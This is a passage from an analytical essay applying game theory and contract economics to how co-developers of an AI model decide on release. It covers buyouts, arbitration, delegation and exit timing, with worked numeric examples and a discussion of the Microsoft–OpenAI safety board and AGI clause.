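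The random draw removes the reason to lie. If the owner that bid 8 were certain to buy, it would want to lower the price by bidding less, and if it were certain to sell, it would want to raise the price by bidding more. Because it is equally likely to buy or sell a quarter of the asset, a change in the price gains it nothing on average. Danino and colleagues prove that honest bidding is always each owner's best choice. The payments also balance, and no group of owners can collude to benefit all its members.

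These guarantees hold when owners have private values and can always pay. They are much weaker when the members of a consortium disagree about safety. Owners whose tests failed would tend to bid low and sell, which would leave the model with the owners who have the most favourable evidence.

### When the partner with the good result buys

The same thing can happen with two partners. The models above concern assets that either owner would continue to use, not an AI model that perhaps nobody should release, so what follows is an inference from them.

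In the worked example without retraining, a safe release gains 1 and an unsafe one loses 3. A's test passed and B's failed. Suppose that whoever buys the model receives the whole gain or loss from releasing it, and that the seller keeps neither a copy nor any liability. A values release at 0.20 on its own evidence. B wants to halt, so the model is worth nothing to B.

A names a price of 0.10 for a half share. B would rather receive 0.10 than pay 0.10 for a model it would shelve, so it sells. If A relies only on its own test, it releases the model and expects to keep 0.10 after paying B. But given both tests, the probability that the model is safe is 0.5 and the expected value of release is −1. B gains 0.10 and A can expect to lose 1.10, so the partners together would have been better off staying deadlocked with the model unreleased.

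If the partners always behaved like this, they would release the model unless both tests failed, as sincere voters would under a consent-to-halt rule. Their expected joint value would be −0.06, compared with the 0.26 they could earn if each could veto release and neither could buy the other out. A buyout clause can thus bring back the unilateralist's curse in a partnership whose voting rule was meant to prevent it. The clause would help if the stakes were reversed, with a safe release gaining 3 and an unsafe one losing 1, because releasing unless both tests fail would then be the best plan.

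A could avoid the mistake by asking why B was willing to sell. If B's test had also passed, and B had taken A's offer as a sign that A's test had passed too, B would have valued the model at 0.765. It would have bought A's half for 0.10, for a net payoff of 0.665, instead of selling its own half for 0.10. A can therefore infer from the sale that B's test failed. Similarly, the informed partner in Brooks and colleagues' model sells to an uninformed proposer only when the value is low. A can't get its money back, but it can still decide not to release the model.

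A sale reveals nothing about B's test if B would have sold whatever the result. B might be short of cash, lack the staff to run the model alone, or want to leave the partnership. The price might also be high enough, above about 0.38 in this example, that B would sell even after a pass. A might pay that much if it also had its own profitable uses for the model.

Often A will be unsure which explanation is right. Let *r* be the probability, in A's view, that B would have sold even after a pass. Given A's own pass, B's test passed with probability 0.68 and failed with probability 0.32. Release is worth 0.765 in the first case and −1 in the second. After B sells, A should release the model only if

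0.68*r* × 0.765 > 0.32 × 1

which means that *r* has to be above about 0.62. So if A is fairly confident that B sold for lack of money, A will release the model even though it has thought carefully about the sale. This is reasonable given what A knows, but it is still the wrong decision whenever B's test failed. A shortage of cash can therefore do more than lower the price that B receives. It can also hide the evidence that A needs.

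The result changes if B remains liable after the sale. Suppose B would still lose 1 from an unsafe release, perhaps because its name is on the model. If A's offer leads B to believe the model has a 0.5 probability of being safe, B expects to lose 0.50 from a release. Selling for 0.10 would leave B with −0.40, while buying for 0.10 and shelving the model would leave it with −0.10. B therefore buys, if it can afford to, and the partners reach the right decision. A contract that frees the seller from all liability makes leaving easier, but it also removes this reason for B to stop a bad release.

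Landeo and Spier mention two contract terms that protect partners against hidden information. One requires the better-informed partner to report events that seriously reduce the company's value. If that requirement covered failed tests, A would learn of B's result before buying. The other term, an earn-out, pays the seller more if the company later proves to be worth more than the price implied. But an earn-out tied to the profits from a release could give B a share of the gain without any of the loss, and therefore a reason to keep quiet about its failed test.

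The partners could instead agree that the seller must hand over all its test results once the buyer has paid, and that the buyer must read them before any release. If the payment is final and the seller has no share in later profits, the seller gains nothing by hiding a failed test. If the buyer could demand a refund after seeing a bad result, the seller would again have a reason to hide it.

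## What happens when one partner or an outside panel has the last word?

A buyout puts one owner in charge of the model. Partners can instead both keep their shares and agree in advance to give one of them a casting vote or to let an outsider settle disputes. They can also avoid shared control by making one partner the sole owner from the start.

### Giving one partner a casting vote

If two partners have one vote each and A also has a casting vote, A's choice always prevails. In the running example without retraining, the partners earn 0.10 if A follows only its own test, compared with 0.26 if A also takes B's test into account.

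If both care only about the joint payoff, A can recover the missing 0.16 by letting B vote first and openly, because B's vote then reveals its test result. If a contract made them vote at the same time, A would have to vote without this information.

B's evidence matters less if A's test is more accurate. If A's test were right 90% of the time and B's 80%, A's decision would be worth 0.30 without B's result and 0.33 with it. If A's test were right more than about 92% of the time, passing it would justify releasing the model even if the model had failed B's test, so A would lose nothing by ignoring B's result. But partners may disagree about whose test is better, and each has a reason to overrate its own.

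When the partners have different stakes, giving the casting vote to the wrong partner can do harm. In the earlier example, B had more to lose from an unsafe release. A casting vote would let B veto a release, whereas it would let A force one. B should therefore have the casting vote, although this helps only if B can verify A's test result.

Rotating the casting vote works better for decisions that the partners can reverse, such as a budget. If A publishes the weights while it holds the vote, B can't recall them the next year, but A can reverse B's decision to halt a release. The partner more eager to release therefore needs to hold the vote only once to get its way. If each partner followed only its own test, the result would be the same as sincere voting under a consent-to-halt rule. The partners could avoid this by requiring both to consent to anything irreversible, whoever holds the casting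 vote.

### Taking advice or handing over authority

If only A knows the relevant facts and can't prove them, B can ask A for advice and then decide, or let A decide. Wouter Dessein's 2002 article *Authority and Communication in Organizations* compares these options.

A simple case shows the trade-off. A model needs between 0 and 10 months of further safety work, with every length equally likely. Partner A knows the right length. Partner B wants exactly that length, but A wants one month more, perhaps because a faulty release would hurt its reputation. B's loss is the square of the error, so a two-month error is four times as bad as a one-month error.

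If B decides without advice, it chooses 5 months and its average loss is 8.33. If A decides, the work always takes one month too long, and B's loss is 1. If B asks for advice, A is tempted to exaggerate, so B can't trust a precise figure. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that vague advice can still be credible. A can credibly tell B whether the work needs more or less than 3 months, and B then chooses 6.5 months if it needs more and 1.5 if it needs less. If the work needed exactly 3 months, A would want 4, which is equally far from both choices, so A has no reason to mislead B. B's average loss is then 3.08.

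| Extra time that A wants | B's loss without advice | B's loss after A's advice | B's loss if A decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 8.33 | 1.59 | 0.25 |
| 1 month | 8.33 | 3.08 | 1.00 |
| 2 months | 8.33 | 6.08 | 4.00 |
| 3 months | 8.33 | 8.33 | 9.00 |

B should keep the decision only if A wants more than about 2.9 extra months. At that point A's advice is already useless to B, because A would recommend a long delay whatever it knew. Dessein finds more generally that the less informed party should hand over authority if its uncertainty is large compared with the other party's bias.

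This argument is weaker for a simple choice between releasing and halting, because A has only two options to recommend. If B is willing to follow A's recommendation, B gets the same result by listening as by delegating. B would be unwilling only if it expected to do better by ignoring A. Delegation is therefore mainly useful to B for questions of degree, such as how long to test a model or how many users to admit at first.

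Dessein also found that a party that delegates usually does worse if it keeps a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A would tailor its proposals to get past the veto, so they would reflect less of what A knows. But his analysis doesn't treat irreversible mistakes separately. Co-developers might therefore let the better-informed partner run the testing without interference and still require both partners' consent before anyone publishes the weights.

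### Making one partner the sole owner

In *Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values*, Jehiel and Pauzner (2004) asked which initial division of ownership works best if one partner will later know more than the other. Their example is a start-up owned by an inventor and a venture-capital fund. The inventor knows more about the project, and that information matters to both partners, but the fund may be the better owner if the next stage is mostly marketing.

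Suppose A will learn how much a model is worth to it, a figure equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 million. The model's worth to B is $5 million plus 80% of A's figure, but B doesn't learn anything before they trade. A should therefore own the model if its figure is above $25 million, and B should own it if the figure is lower.

No price achieves this without a subsidy. For A to sell whenever it should, the price for the whole model must be at least $25 million, but in those cases the model is worth only $15 million to B on average. For A to buy whenever it should, the price must be no more than $25 million, but in those cases the model is worth $55 million to B on average. B would overpay when it bought and undercharge when it sold, so it wouldn't agree.

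Without a subsidy, the best arrangement in Jehiel and Pauzner's model has two prices. In this example, A may sell its share at a price that values the whole model at $8.3 million, buy B's share at a price that values it at $75 million, or do nothing. B breaks even on average at both prices. But A trades only if its figure is below $8.3 million or above $75 million, so in two-thirds of cases the partners keep the shares they started with. Those shares therefore matter a great deal:

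| Initial owner | Average value achieved | Subsidy needed for full efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | $50.3 million | $2.5 million |
| A and B equally | $49.2 million | $12.5 million |
| B alone | $48.1 million | $22.5 million |

The best possible average is $50.6 million. A sole owner sometimes keeps the model when it should have sold it to the other partner. This happens in only a sixth of cases if A is the owner, but in half of all cases if B is.

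Equal shares don't help here as they did when both partners had private values, because only A has private information and A is hardest to satisfy in the cases near $25 million, whatever the shares. In examples like this one, the sole owner should be whichever partner would value the asset more on average, even if the other is better informed. If the model were worth another $10 million to B in every case, B should own it from the start.

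The partners could choose the sole owner by lottery before A learned anything. In this example, a coin toss would achieve the same $49.2 million as equal shares. Jehiel and Pauzner also show that the partners need no mediator if A sets both prices before it learns the model's value. A would then choose the best pair of prices, because B accepts only terms on which it expects to break even and A keeps the remaining gain.

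The case for sole ownership assumes that half of an asset is worth roughly half of the whole. If joint control makes the asset much less valuable, both partners are more eager to separate, and shared ownership can sometimes lead to an efficient outcome. The case also assumes that only one partner has private information. When both have it and their positions are symmetric, Jehiel and Pauzner note, equal shares minimise the subsidy. Two co-developers with their own safety tests are closer to this symmetric case, while a laboratory that trains a model and an investor that only pays for it are closer to the case where only one partner has private information.

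The problem is harder when the less informed partner could make better use of a good model. Suppose B, the less informed partner, is a cloud company with millions of customers, and A is a small laboratory. B should own the model if it is good, but A should keep it if it is mediocre, because only A would work to improve it. Any price high enough to persuade A to give up a good model would also persuade A to give up a mediocre one. Jehiel and Pauzner prove that no division of shares and no subsidy can produce the efficient result in such a case.

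They suggest that partners might do better by delaying part of the payment until the buyer has seen how the asset performs, for example through royalties. But if A's private information is only a forecast, later profits may be poor evidence of what A knew at the time. Jehiel and Pauzner leave out the effect of the initial shares on how hard each partner works. An inventor with no stake might not build the model at all.

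### What an arbitrator can learn

An arbitrator has no commercial reason to favour either partner but usually knows less than they do. Suppose the arbitrator in the running example wants to maximise the joint payoff. Whatever the tests found, A's other interests lead it to argue for release, and B's lead it to argue for halting. If neither can prove its test result, A always claims a pass and B always claims a fail. The arbitrator learns nothing and has to halt, which gives a lower joint payoff than letting either partner follow its own test.

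| What the arbitrator knows | Best decision | Expected joint value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the partners' claims | Always halt | 0 |
| The result of its own test | Release after a pass | 0.10 |
| Both partners' results | Release after two passes | 0.26 |
| Both partners' results and its own | Release after at least two passes | 0.29 |

The arbitrator's test is as accurate as the partners' tests, and its errors are independent of theirs. On these figures, access to the partners' records is worth more than a new test. A clause that appoints an expert but doesn't let that expert demand the partners' test results may therefore achieve very little.

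Opposing interests can bring out evidence that both partners hold. If a shared report favours halting, B has a strong reason to show it to the arbitrator, even if A would prefer to hide it. But only A has its private test results, so the arbitrator needs the power to order A to produce them, or at least enough knowledge of what A tested to draw conclusions from a refusal.

### Final-offer arbitration

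An ordinary arbitrator can impose any outcome, and many people expect arbitrators to compromise. This encourages the parties to exaggerate. Suppose A wants a long period of further testing, B wants a short one, and the arbitrator splits the difference. If B asks for no further testing, A can get 6 months by asking for 12, or 10 months by asking for 20.

Under final-offer arbitration, each party submits one proposal and the arbitrator must choose between them. An extreme proposal is risky because the arbitrator will probably choose the other one. Major League Baseball uses this method for salary disputes.

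Suppose both partners think the arbitrator's view of the right period is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 7 months, and the arbitrator picks the closer proposal. In equilibrium, B proposes 3 months and A proposes 7, and each wins half the time, so the average outcome is 5 months. If A asked for 9 months, it would win only when the arbitrator favoured more than 6, a quarter of the time, and the average would fall to 4.5. If A asked for 5 months, it would win three quarters of the time, but the average would again be 4.5.

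The rule therefore limits exaggeration but doesn't make the partners' proposals converge. The gap between them depends on how unpredictable the arbitrator is. If the partners expected the arbitrator to favor a figure between 4.5 and 5.5 months, one would propose 4.5 and the other 5.5. Arbitrators have little precedent to follow on how safe an AI model should be, so proposals could be far apart. Partners that particularly fear losing would make more moderate proposals.

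The arbitrator can also learn from the proposals. Robert Gibbons showed this in 1988 for wage disputes in which the employer and the union both know facts that the arbitrator doesn't. In a dispute over testing, suppose both partners have seen a worrying result. B might then ask for 5 months instead of 3, because the shorter period would be hard to defend, and the arbitrator could infer that the problem is real. The inference would be weaker if only A had seen the result, because B's proposal wouldn't change.

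However, a final-offer arbitrator can't choose the best option if nobody proposed it. In the worked example, retraining is best after one pass and one fail. If A proposes release and B proposes halting, the arbitrator has to pick one of the two and will choose halting. A could do better by proposing retraining, but it would have to realise in advance that release would lose. Ordinary arbitration is safer when there is a valuable middle option and the arbitrator can inspect the evidence. Final offers are more useful for settling a number, such as a price or a delay, that the partners would otherwise exaggerate.

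### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have tried both a joint safety board and an outside expert panel. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, which OpenAI (2025) put at roughly 27% of the company and valued at about $135 billion. Microsoft also licenses OpenAI's technology, but the two companies don't co-own a model. Their agreements are still useful evidence because OpenAI develops the models and knows more about them, while Microsoft depends on them commercially.

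The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases. They have published little about how it votes or what happens when its members disagree. The best-known dispute about it is over what it decided. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member, later learned that it had approved only one.

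In a public interview, Toner has since accused Altman more broadly of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (*Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, Bloomberg, in South China Morning Post). OpenAI replied that an independent review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman in 2023 over concerns about product safety or security (Fortune, 2024). This reply concerns the reasons for the dismissal and doesn't establish how many enhancements the joint board had approved.

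If Hagey's account is right, the directors couldn't rely on the joint board's approval because they heard about it from an executive with an interest in the outcome. Co-developers could easily avoid this by sending a written record of each decision directly to both partners' boards.

A review is also weaker than a veto. OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft not to launch its GPT-4-based Bing chatbot as early as it did in 2023, but Microsoft launched it anyway. A partner that can run the model itself may only have to listen to objections, unless a contract makes them binding.

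### From a declaration to an expert panel

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI also had a clause on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

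People could disagree about which work counts under the charter's definition and how to compare performance. Willison cites a 2024 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that the companies had adopted a financial test in 2023. Under this test, they would recognise AGI only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure past profits, but deciding whether a system is able to generate future profits still takes judgement. A system could also be very profitable without being very capable.

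In October 2025, the companies added an independent expert panel. OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but the panel would have to verify the declaration. This mattered to several of Microsoft's rights:

- Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first.
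- Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to sell access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- Its licence for models and products would last through 2032 in any case, and would cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

The research rights extended to models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so the panel's verdict mattered a great deal. Each of the first three rights was valuable to Microsoft and costly to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. The panel was well suited to stopping a premature declaration but less clearly suited to discovering AGI on its own, because under the published terms it began work only after OpenAI made a claim. This limitation was a smaller problem for the payments, since OpenAI had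 little financial reason to stay silent. It would be more serious if partners used a similar panel to detect dangers, because the developer could lose money by reporting them.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They agreed to new terms two months later.

### Replacing the trigger with dates

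Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but subject to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Microsoft keeps its licence for OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

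AGI wasn't the only reason for the change, and perhaps not the main one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would breach their contract. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) cites a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who told the Financial Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. OpenAI described a process for winding down transfers of its most advanced research, except where Microsoft needs that research to sell products.

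Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, described the loss of exclusivity as a further revision in late July. Microsoft had already given up exclusivity in April, so the article may be late coverage of the same deal.

A fixed date removes the argument over whether somebody has reached a threshold. It also makes OpenAI's statements about its progress slightly more credible to Microsoft, since claiming to have reached AGI no longer saves OpenAI any money under the contract. Likewise, if a co-developer's payments depended on what it said about a model, its partner would have to discount those statements.

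But a date can't respond to events. Suppose two partners want an arrangement to end when a model reaches some capability, which is equally likely to happen in any of the next five years. Each year by which they miss the right moment costs them 1. A can observe the capability and gains from ending the arrangement early, so if it can declare the threshold alone, it does so in year 1. A panel always recognises the capability once it exists, but it sometimes approves a false claim, and A can apply every year. The average costs are then:

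| How the arrangement ends | Average cost |
|---|---|
| A declares the threshold alone | 2.0 |
| Fixed end in year 3 | 1.2 |
| Panel that approves 40% of false claims | 1.2 |
| Panel that approves 20% of false claims | 0.7 |
| Panel that approves no false claims | 0 |

In this example, even a mediocre panel does better than a fixed date, which does much better than a declaration by the interested party. But repeated claims are dangerous, because a panel that approves 20% of false claims has a 59% chance of approving at least one out of four. Partners could reduce this risk by limiting how often A may apply or by making it pay for failed applications.

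The example leaves out how the uncertainty affects the partners while they wait. B may invest less if its rights could end next year, and both may spend heavily on preparing for a dispute. The fixed date may be better if the event is unlikely to happen before then, or if nobody can define the event well enough for a panel to judge. AGI is an especially awkward trigger because experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system qualified.

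Partners can also remove a trigger without changing what they expect to pay each other. Suppose A pays B 10 a year for up to five years, and after each year there is a 20% chance that a trigger will end the payments. B expects about 33.6 in total. Fixed payments of about 6.7 a year for all five years are worth the same if both sides agree on the probability and ignore interest. A cap like the one in the April agreement could serve a similar purpose by limiting the total in return for certainty.

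A fixed end date for payments can give a partner a reason to delay a release. If OpenAI still owes Microsoft a share of revenue late in 2030, it could save money by holding back a lucrative product until January. The Irish Times gives the share as 20%, so a delay that moved $1 billion of sales into the new year would save $200 million. This incentive disappears once the payments reach their cap. If co-developers suspect a fault in their model, the incentive to delay might be useful, but only by accident, because the date is unrelated to the evidence of a fault.

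A date for ending payments also doesn't determine who may release a model. The October 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria", but in its announcement OpenAI didn't state the criteria or who would apply them. That provision was much more relevant than the definition of AGI to the decision that divides co-developers.

### Dividing the decisions instead of the votes

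Some collaborations avoid a casting vote by giving each partner the final say over different things. In *Position*, Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026) propose a standard contract of this kind for companies and universities that develop models together. The university controls whatever the partners make before training on the company's data, including architectures, code, benchmarks and untrained weights, and commits to publishing it. The company controls any weights trained on its private data.

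The proposal draws on a real agreement. In 2024, a university team wanted to use a marketplace's records of millions of negotiations to train an AI negotiator. The lawyers argued for months and exchanged dozens of drafts. The marketplace's first draft would have given it ownership of all the results, including methods that revealed nothing about its data. The researchers resolved the dispute by defining "The Science" precisely and assigning it to the university.

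Under the final contract, the company has 30 days to check a paper for confidential information, and it can delay publication by up to 90 days to seek a patent. It can't suppress the paper by claiming that the science itself is confidential. The university may use the trained weights to run evaluations and publish its findings, but it may not distribute the weights or use them commercially.

If the partners train a public model further on company data, the original weights remain public and the company owns the new ones. Bergemann and colleagues argue that an auditor could check compliance from records of what left the company's servers. Their experience comes from a single agreement, but it suggests that partners can prevent some disputes by listing exactly what each one controls.

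This gives the company the same control over release as sole ownership would, but by prior agreement. The company can release the trained model even if the university objects, and the university can't release it without the company's consent. But the university has some influence because it can evaluate the weights and publish its findings. If its tests uncovered a serious fault, it could tell the public as long as the paper revealed no confidential data, so the company would have a reason to listen before releasing the model. The 30-day review limits this influence, because the company could release the model before the paper appeared. Co-developers that adopted the template could address this by requiring the company to wait until the university had finished its evaluation.

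## Do joint projects run too long or stop too early as evidence comes in?

Waiting for an evaluation improves a decision but takes time, and there is always another evaluation to wait for. Partners in a long project therefore choose every month whether to stop or to continue and learn a little more. Knowing when a single owner would stop helps show whether the partners stop too early or too late.

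### When a single owner should stop

Suppose the owner's staff and computers could earn 1 a month on other work. The project is equally likely to be good or bad. A good project has a success, such as a product that sells, about once every ten months. Each success is worth 30, so a good project earns 3 a month on average. A bad project never succeeds and earns nothing, so a single success proves that the project is good. The owner discounts future income at 2% a month.

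Let *p* be the owner's current probability that the project is good. Another month of work earns 3*p* on average. It also has a 0.1*p* chance of producing the first success, which would raise the value of the owner's future income from 1/0.02 = 50 to 3/0.02 = 150. That chance is worth 0.1*p* × 100 = 10*p*. Continuing is therefore worth 13*p* a month, while stopping is worth 1, so the owner should continue as long as *p* is above 1/13, or about 0.077. Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, gives the general formula for this cutoff:

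*p** = *μs* / (*μg* + *g* − *s*)

Here *s* is the monthly income from stopping, *g* is the average monthly income from a good project, and *μ* is the discount rate divided by the rate at which successes arrive, which is 0.2 in the example.

Each month without a success lowers *p*, which reaches 1/3 after about 7 months. From then on, the project's expected monthly income is less than the owner could earn elsewhere. But the owner should continue for about 18 more months, until about month 25, because a success would be valuable enough to justify the expected loss.

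Losses alone therefore don't show that a project has run too long. *Experimentation under Uninsurable Idiosyncratic Risk* (Miao and Wang, 2007) likewise finds that an entrepreneur who is still learning may sensibly stay in business even if the project's net present value is negative, and that one who strongly dislikes risk may close a business whose net present value is positive.

### Waiting for the other partner to give way

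Two partners may both want to settle a dispute and still delay, because each hopes the other will concede first. Economists call this a war of attrition. Suppose each month of deadlock costs each partner *c*, and a partner gains *v* if the other concedes first, for example because the one that concedes has to pay to close the project.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each partner is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If the other partner concedes at a rate of *x* a month, waiting brings an expected gain of *xv* a month and a loss of *c* a month, so *x* must equal *c*/*v*. Since either partner may concede, the deadlock ends at a rate of 2*c*/*v* a month and lasts *v*/(2*c*) months on average. Together the partners lose 2*c* a month, so their expected joint loss is *v*.

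If *v* is 12 and *c* is 1, each partner concedes at a rate of 1/12 a month. The average delay is 6 months, which costs the partners 12 in total, as much as the winner gains. The partners have a 14% chance of still being deadlocked after a year.

A penalty for delay would shorten the dispute without saving the partners anything. If waiting cost each of them 2 a month, the average delay would fall to 3 months, but the joint cost would still be 12. Reducing what a partner gains by holding out would be better. If agreeing in advance to share the closing costs lowered *v* to 6, the average delay and the joint cost would both halve.

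During this delay, which averages 6 months, the partners either keep paying for training or hold back a release, depending on the default.

In this equilibrium, oddly, the partner with the lower waiting cost is more likely to concede first. Suppose waiting costs A 1 a month and B 3. A has to concede at a rate of 3/12 to keep B indifferent between waiting and conceding, while B concedes at only 1/12, so A gives way first 75% of the time. Real partners might settle on another equilibrium, in which B expects A to hold out and concedes immediately, so neither incurs a cost of delay.

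Private information explains more convincingly who gives way. In *Exit Game with Private Information*, Kwon and Palczewski (2022) study two competing firms, each of which knows what it would gain by leaving the market but not what its rival would gain. When one leaves, the other gains a monopoly. In equilibrium, firms with better alternatives leave sooner, so the longer a firm stays, the less its rival thinks that firm could earn elsewhere.

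The rate of leaving is again *c*/*v*. Suppose a firm can leave with 100, which would earn 2 a month elsewhere, or stay and earn 1 a month. Waiting then costs it 1 a month (*c*). If a monopoly is worth 112, the firm gains 12 (*v*) by outlasting its rival, so it is willing to wait only if the rival leaves at a rate of at least 1/12 a month. In Kwon and Palczewski's model, market conditions also change at random, and firms leave only when conditions are bad enough.

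Kwon and Palczewski cite studies in which many firms in declining industries left too late and lost heavily. A firm left with a monopoly gains from its rival's exit, but a co-developer whose partner leaves may lose data or computers that the project needs. The remaining partner's gain could then be small or even negative, so neither partner would have much reason to outlast the other.

### When a partner hides bad news

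*Private Learning and Exit Decisions in Collaboration* (Guo and Roesler, 2016) models two partners working on a project that can succeed even if it is bad, though less often than if it is good. A partner that works may privately discover that the project is bad, whereas in a war of attrition both partners know about the problem. The informed partner can leave, which reveals the bad news, or it can say nothing, stop working and stay in the hope that the other's work will produce a success that benefits both.

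Suppose a success is worth 10 to each partner, and full-time work costs a partner 1 a month. If the project is bad, one partner's work has a 5% chance of success each month. That chance is worth 0.5 to the partner, less than the work costs, so a partner that knows the project is bad stops working. It could leave and earn 0.2 a month elsewhere. Staying without working is worth 0.5 a month multiplied by the chance that the other partner is still working, so it stays as long as that chance is above 0.4.

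A partner working at full effort on a bad project has a 15% chance each month of discovering that it is bad. The chance that the partner has not yet discovered this stays above 0.4 for the first 5.5 months without a success. A partner that makes the discovery during that time keeps quiet. The other partner's work then costs 1 a month and brings the two of them an expected 1, and together they give up the 0.4 they could earn elsewhere.

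Guo and Roesler find an equilibrium with three phases. At first, partners who learn bad news about the project stop working but never leave. Later they leave gradually, because the other partner has probably learned the same news and stopped working too. In the last phase, they leave as soon as they learn the bad news. Once one partner leaves, the other follows.

A partner's decision to stay is evidence that it has found no bad news only if bad news might have made it leave. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A has found a fatal flaw. If A would leave within a month half the time after finding one, and would otherwise stay, then B should lower its estimate to 25% if A is still there after a month. If A would stay in any case, the estimate should remain 40%. Early in the project, an informed partner has the most to gain from staying, so B would be wrong to take A's presence then as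 reassurance.

Collaboration comes closer to the best the partners could achieve when they have better alternatives. If the informed partner could earn 0.6 a month elsewhere, more than the 0.5 it could hope to get by staying, it would leave at once and its partner would learn the bad news. A contract could have the same effect by paying a partner that withdraws from a failing project. But if the payment were too large, partners would also withdraw from good projects.

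A safety flaw changes these incentives. In Guo and Roesler's model, a bad project does no harm if it succeeds, so the informed partner has no reason to fear the other partner's work. A co-developer that would share the blame for an unsafe release has more reason to disclose the flaw. The model fits better if the private information is that training probably won't produce a useful product, or if the other partner would bear most of the harm.

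The better-informed partner doesn't always leave first. Cetemen and Margaria (2024) study two competitors in a declining market who each learn about demand from their own customers (*Exit Dilemma*). The larger firm usually knows more because it has more customers, but the smaller firm leaves first under some conditions and the larger one under others. A small laboratory therefore can't assume a project is healthy just because a cloud company with millions of users is still part of it.

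### When partners steer the project towards themselves

A partner that expects the collaboration to end may also change the direction of the work. In *Termination and Coordination in Partnerships* (Minehart and Neeman, 1999), two firms develop something together, and then the one that values it more should take it over. Partner A is more likely to be that firm. Partner B can follow A's plan or secretly work towards a version that suits B.

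For example, suppose that under A's plan, A's value for the result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and B's anywhere between 0 and 2. If B follows its own plan, the ranges are 0 to 6 for A and 0 to 3 for B. B's average value rises from 1 to 1.5, but the average value to whichever partner values the result more falls from 5.07 to 3.25.

Some division of shares still lets the partners separate efficiently, but Minehart and Neeman show that no contract can always make B follow the better plan. The two goals also call for different shares. A larger share for A makes separation easier, because A will probably end up as the owner, but B may need a larger share as an incentive to build what A wants.

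Buyout terms also affect this incentive. Minehart and Neeman find that a buy-sell clause usually does better than an auction if partner B names the price, because B can then claim part of the value it helped create for partner A. One co-developer might train the model for its own customers while the other believes they are still working towards a common goal. The partners could then halt a project that would have been worth continuing under the original plan.

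### Fear of losing control

Projects tend to run too long in the models of attrition and hidden news, but Strulovici identifies a force that makes groups give up too early. In his model, group members vote repeatedly on whether to continue a risky project or return to a safe alternative. Members learn only gradually whether they benefit from the project, and some may gain while others lose.

This example uses the figures from the single-owner example, but A and B now share the project. Each has an independent 50% chance of gaining from it, so the model might suit A's products but not B's. A partner that gains earns 3 a month on average, a partner that doesn't earns nothing, and each earns 1 a month if they stop. Each partner can see the other's successes.

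Suppose first that either partner can stop the project. If one has had a success and the other hasn't, the unsuccessful partner decides when to stop, and does so at month 25. A success is worth less to a partner than to a single owner because the other partner may soon end the project. Both partners anticipate this, so if neither has succeeded, they stop after about 16 months, when each has a 17% chance of gaining.

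Now suppose that both must agree to stop. The first partner to succeed will insist on continuing forever, so the other can no longer leave. When neither has succeeded, a month of work is worth 3*p* in current income and 10*p* for the chance of one's own success. There is also a 0.1*p* chance that the other partner succeeds. The partner still waiting would then have prospects worth 150*p* instead of the 50 it could get by stopping. The partners stop when

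3*p* + 10*p* + 0.1*p*(150*p* − 50) = 1

which happens when *p* is about 0.105, after 21 months.

| Who can stop the project | Neither has succeeded | Only one has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Either partner | Stop after 16 months | Stop after 25 months |
| Both must agree | Stop after 21 months | Never stop |
| Best joint decision | Stop after 21 months | Never stop |

Requiring both partners to agree to stop works perfectly here because a partner that gains earns 3 a month, which is more than the 2 they would earn together by stopping. If it earned only 1.5, it would still insist on continuing, even when the other had almost no chance of gaining. Together they would then earn about 0.5 a month less than if they stopped.

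A member may find that the others end a project that benefits it, which Strulovici calls winner frustration, or continue one that doesn't, which he calls the loser trap. Changing the number of votes needed to continue reduces one danger but increases the other, so no fixed voting rule is best for every project.

Payments could help if the partners can agree on them. When either partner can stop the project, a successful partner at month 25 would gain 2 a month from continuing, while the other expects to lose about 0.77 a month. Both would benefit if the successful partner paid the other 1 a month to continue.

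Strulovici proves that majority voting in his basic model ends projects sooner than would be best for the whole group. Members who haven't succeeded will continue on less encouraging evidence once some others have succeeded, because the project is then less likely to end just after they succeed themselves. In a very large group, each member has so little control that it votes as if there were nothing to learn. With the figures used here, members without a success would vote to stop after about 7 months.

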